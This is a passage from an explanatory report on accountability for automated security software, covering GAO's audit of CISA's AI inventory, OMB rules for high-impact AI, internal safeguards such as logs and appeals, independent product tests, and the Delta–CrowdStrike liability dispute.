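The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already found mistakes in an earlier inventory. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined the department's 2022 inventory, which included two uses of AI for cybersecurity. One scored the reliability of threat reports that companies and agencies share. In July 2023, after several interviews and document requests, CISA staff told the auditors that this scoring system was not AI.

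The entry had stayed on the list because each office relied on another. The department's technology office left it to CISA to judge whether CISA's own submissions were AI, and otherwise relied on a review of IT purchases that did not cover that question. CISA's engineers did not understand how to remove an entry and deferred to two other CISA offices. The tool was still on the list in November 2023.

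The tool was also on the December 2024 list, under a new name, and CISA now described it as "AI-driven" without explaining the change. Department officials had told GAO that the tool met the government's broad definition of AI, so the disagreement may be about the definition rather than how the tool works.

GAO criticised CISA's handling of data for the other tool, which flags personal information in threat reports so that analysts can remove it. CISA had not documented where the data used to develop the tool came from or assessed whether that data was reliable. GAO did not audit the anomaly detection, so the audit provides no evidence about how often those alerts are wrong.

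GAO has since closed all eight of its recommendations as implemented. CISA now tracks the tool's false detection rate on a dashboard that analysts monitor monthly, and its privacy office reviews the tool twice a year. GAO, an outside body, asked questions, judged the answers and kept its recommendations open until CISA acted. The audit therefore met every part of Bovens's definition except, perhaps, serious consequences.

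### The current federal rules

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced the rules that governed the 2024 inventory. The new memo has similar elements but leaves more to each agency, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2026).

Under OMB's memo, an AI use is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights, critical infrastructure or access to government services. It can be high-impact even if a person, such as a security analyst, oversees it. The memo's list of risks also covers software that "silently declines to take an action", a description that fits software that fails to raise an alert.

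An agency must test a high-impact use before deployment and monitor it afterwards. A reviewer who did not help develop the software must examine the impact assessment, and the person who accepts the risk must sign it. People affected by the decisions must be able to get a timely human review and appeal "when appropriate". Software may act without approval if waiting for a person is not feasible, but the agency must still decide who oversees the software and who answers for it.

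The 2025 inventories listed 3,611 uses of AI across the government, 445 of them high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs classified "AI Behavioral Anomaly Detection w/ Automated Enforcement", a product from the security company Forescout, as high-impact. The automated enforcement may explain why the department treated its anomaly detection more strictly than CISA treated its own.

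Agencies still have a lot of discretion. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that DHS listed 51 high-impact uses in January 2026 and exempted another 46 that the rules presumed to be high-impact. DHS usually argued that the software only supported a decision. Many security tools could qualify for the same exemption.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using high-impact AI. DHS did not publish its updated inventory until July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Its border agency had downgraded an identity-checking tool without giving a reason and deleted its earlier description of the safeguards. None of FedScoop's examples is a CISA tool, but they show that an agency can later make a public record less informative.

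OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they use certain off-the-shelf AI without listing each use, unless the use is high-impact. Much ordinary commercial security software could therefore be missing from their lists.

### Arrangements inside an organisation

As a first step towards making its alerts easier to answer for, a company can name an owner for every threshold and automatic action. The owner should have the power to change the setting and a duty to explain it. This catches settings that nobody chose, such as a default lock. It fails if the owner signs without understanding the system, and naming a junior analyst would only make it official that someone with little control takes the blame. OMB encourages agencies to choose officials who answer for the outcome of the work, because such an owner has a reason to care about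 lockouts as well as break-ins.

The owner also needs logs to reconstruct the decision. These should include the events, the score, the model version, the threshold at the time and the name of anyone who approved or reversed the action. The raw events are not enough, because a product that keeps updating its baseline might score the same session differently a month later. In the earlier example, 400 downloads exceeded a threshold of 286 files but not a threshold of 405. If the company raised the threshold after the lockout and kept no record of the old one, it could not explain why the software had acted. Logs also omit any activity that the sensors did not record, and they are useful only if someone reads them.

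Staged release with a quick rollback catches faults that affect many people at once, but it is much worse at catching rare ones. If a company tries a new rule on 100 employees and the rule wrongly locks out 1 in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that the trial will lock out nobody. A rollback also withdraws the rule without undoing its effects. Railway's engineers withdrew their faulty rules in nine minutes, but customers waited hours for their programs to recover.

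Published error measures let people outside the security team see patterns that they couldn't see in a single case. Useful measures include wrongful lockouts per 1,000 employees and the median time to restore access. The company should also break these figures down by shift and similar groups, because a low overall lockout rate, like a low false positive rate, can hide a much higher rate among night workers. The figures still omit undetected attacks, and a security team can make them look better by recording its mistakes as benign triggers.

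Notice and a quick appeal help a person who has lost access, as long as they can appeal without using the locked account. A phone number on the lock screen would have helped the employee at the conference. Whoever answers needs the authority to unlock the account and a good way to check the caller's identity, since attackers also phone help desks pretending to be employees. An appeal catches only errors that somebody notices, and organisations may decide that an appeal process is unnecessary. FedScoop reports that DHS marked one as "not applicable" for a high-impact airport screening tool, although a policy expert FedScoop interviewed thought the tool could lead to someone being denied travel or detained.

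Employers should not discipline anyone based on a score alone. In the earlier table of 10,000 sessions, the software flagged 80, of which 72 were harmless. The other eight were attacks, but even then the culprit could have been a thief using an innocent employee's password. Before disciplining anyone, managers should therefore have evidence independent of the score and hear the employee's explanation. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if agencies use it to recommend disciplinary action against federal staff. A ban on discipline based on a score alone would have less effect on a manager who starts with the score and then searches a year of logs for some other breach of the rules.

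Incident reports can reveal causes that several companies share, but they depend on people admitting mistakes, and analysts who expect punishment will report fewer of them. US aviation addresses this problem with a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, that has collected reports from pilots, controllers and others since 1976. A similar system for security teams could record wrongful lockouts that are too small for a public post-mortem. It would still miss most wrongly dismissed alerts, because nobody knows that dismissing them was a mistake.

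### Independent tests

Buyers can also look at tests by organisations that do not sell the product. MITRE, a US non-profit, imitates the methods of known attackers and publishes what each product detected. In 2024 it added harmless activity to its evaluations of business security products, which makes it harder for a vendor to do well by flagging everything. MITRE does not rank the products, so vendors can advertise whichever results suit them. Vendors also choose whether to take part, and Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks skipped the 2025 round.

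AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing laboratory, tests security products on clean files and websites as well as malicious ones. To earn its approval for business use, a product must raise no false alarms on common business software. Such a test is well suited to catching bad signatures, such as the one that made McAfee's software quarantine a Windows file, but it covers only the version tested, and a later update could still be wrong.

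Neither kind of test reveals much about models of user behaviour. A laboratory has no employees with months of habits, business trips and changes of role, so it cannot measure how often a baseline would wrongly flag such people, and an employer has to measure that on its own staff.

### Who pays?

Most cybersecurity contracts exclude or cap the damages a vendor owes for losses caused by a failure, the commentator Ilia Kolochenko told Security Management. Suppose a company pays $200,000 a year for software, and the contract limits damages to one year's fees. If the software wrongly shuts down the company's payment server, causing a $1 million loss, the company bears at least $800,000 of it.

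Warranties can also give vendors a financial reason to prefer false alarms to missed attacks. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), part of its annual report, describes a limited warranty that covers some of the costs of a security breach for customers of its managed service, but no similar warranty for wrongful lockouts or outages. A vendor with such terms could still lose customers over false alarms.

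The best-known test of these limits is Delta Air Lines' lawsuit over CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024. The airline cancelled about 7,000 flights and puts its losses at $550 million, partly offset by $50 million in fuel savings, according to the Australian broadcaster 2LT. It sued in a Georgia state court that October. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that Delta accused CrowdStrike of skipping even minimal testing and of releasing the update without a staged rollout.

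In May 2025, the judge allowed Delta to try to prove gross negligence, according to KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta alleges that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error. The judge did not decide whether this was true, but she ruled that the claim could continue based on the allegation and on the CrowdStrike president's admission that the company had done something "horribly wrong", according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*.

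A claim that CrowdStrike entered Delta's computers without permission also survived. According to ch-aviation, CrowdStrike replies that the subscription agreement authorised its updates. The dispute matters for automated security generally because many customers give vendors standing permission to change software on their machines and seldom review each change.

Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* overstates the ruling by presenting it as a defeat for Delta. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability and fair business law claims, and the judge dismissed only part of its fraud claim. When CrowdStrike filed its annual report in March 2026, the case had not reached trial and the two sides were still gathering evidence from each other.

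The outcome could depend more on the size of the damages than on who was at fault. According to 2LT, CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the court either to find Delta's case weak or to limit damages to a few million dollars. Such a limit would be around 1% of what Delta says it lost. Courts are often less willing to enforce these limits in cases of gross negligence, which is one reason the gross negligence claim is so important to Delta.

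CrowdStrike has also sued Delta and blames the slow recovery on the airline's outdated systems. Both companies could be partly right, because a vendor can cause a failure that a customer then makes last longer. Similarly, in the example of the locked account, the vendor could be responsible for the mistake and the employer for the six-hour delay.

Passengers have had less success suing CrowdStrike than Delta has. According to CrowdStrike, a federal court dismissed their case in June 2025 because US law bars state-law claims related to airline services, even when the defendant is not an airline. Their appeal was pending in March 2026. They can still pursue Delta over refunds, much as a locked-out employee can complain to the employer but not to the vendor. iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reports that the US government also investigated Delta's handling of the disruption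 and closed the investigation in 2026.

Insurance spreads the losses without settling who was at fault. United Airlines says that seven insurers paid their shares of its claim for the same outage and that Homesite refused to pay $5 million (Insurance Business, *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim*, 2026). Homesite has asked a federal court to rule that it owes nothing, arguing that payment would compensate the airline twice (Romero, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*, 2026).

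CrowdStrike's own costs from the incident came to about $178 million over two financial years, after insurance. Costs like these give vendors a strong reason to avoid failures that ground airlines, but almost no reason to worry about one employee's lockout, which costs too little to justify a lawsuit.

### Does openness help attackers?

The main objection to explaining alerts is that attackers will use the explanations. A thief who knows the download threshold can stay just below it and collect the 400 files over two days. The objection is serious because a public threshold is hard to defend.

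Secrecy offers only limited protection, though. A thief who started with a range of 35 to 500 files and halved it with each attempt would need at most nine attempts to find a fixed threshold. Attackers can also buy many security products and study them. But every attempt that goes over the threshold raises an alert, and the thief may lose a stolen account as a result, so keeping the threshold secret still makes an attack slower and riskier.

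A company can protect its thresholds and still answer for its decisions if it gives different people different information:

| Audience | What they receive | What the company withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Public or all staff | What the company monitors, total errors and how to appeal | Thresholds and individual cases |
| Person affected | The events behind the action and how to correct a mistake | The exact threshold, in most cases |
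| Auditor | Thresholds, model versions, full logs and test results | Nothing needed to check the decision |

The employee at the conference needs to know that the software reacted to a sign-in from a new country and 400 downloads. A thief who had done both would learn from this explanation only that the company noticed them. That could help with the next attempt, but the lockout has already revealed much of it. If the consequences are serious, such as dismissal, the employee may also need to know the threshold, and the law may require the employer to explain more.

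When the suspect is an employee, the timing of the notice can matter more than its content. An employee who learns of an investigation early might delete the evidence. An employer could reasonably delay the notice until investigators have copied the relevant files, but it should set a deadline, because otherwise an innocent person could wait indefinitely to be told.

Confidential disclosure to auditors works only if the auditors can test what the organisation tells them. GAO began auditing DHS in September 2022, but CISA staff did not say until July 2023 that one of the two listed tools was not AI. Nothing in the public inventory indicated this. An auditor who received only a written summary from the vendor might also have missed it, and one whose fees depend on the vendor's goodwill would have less reason to keep asking.
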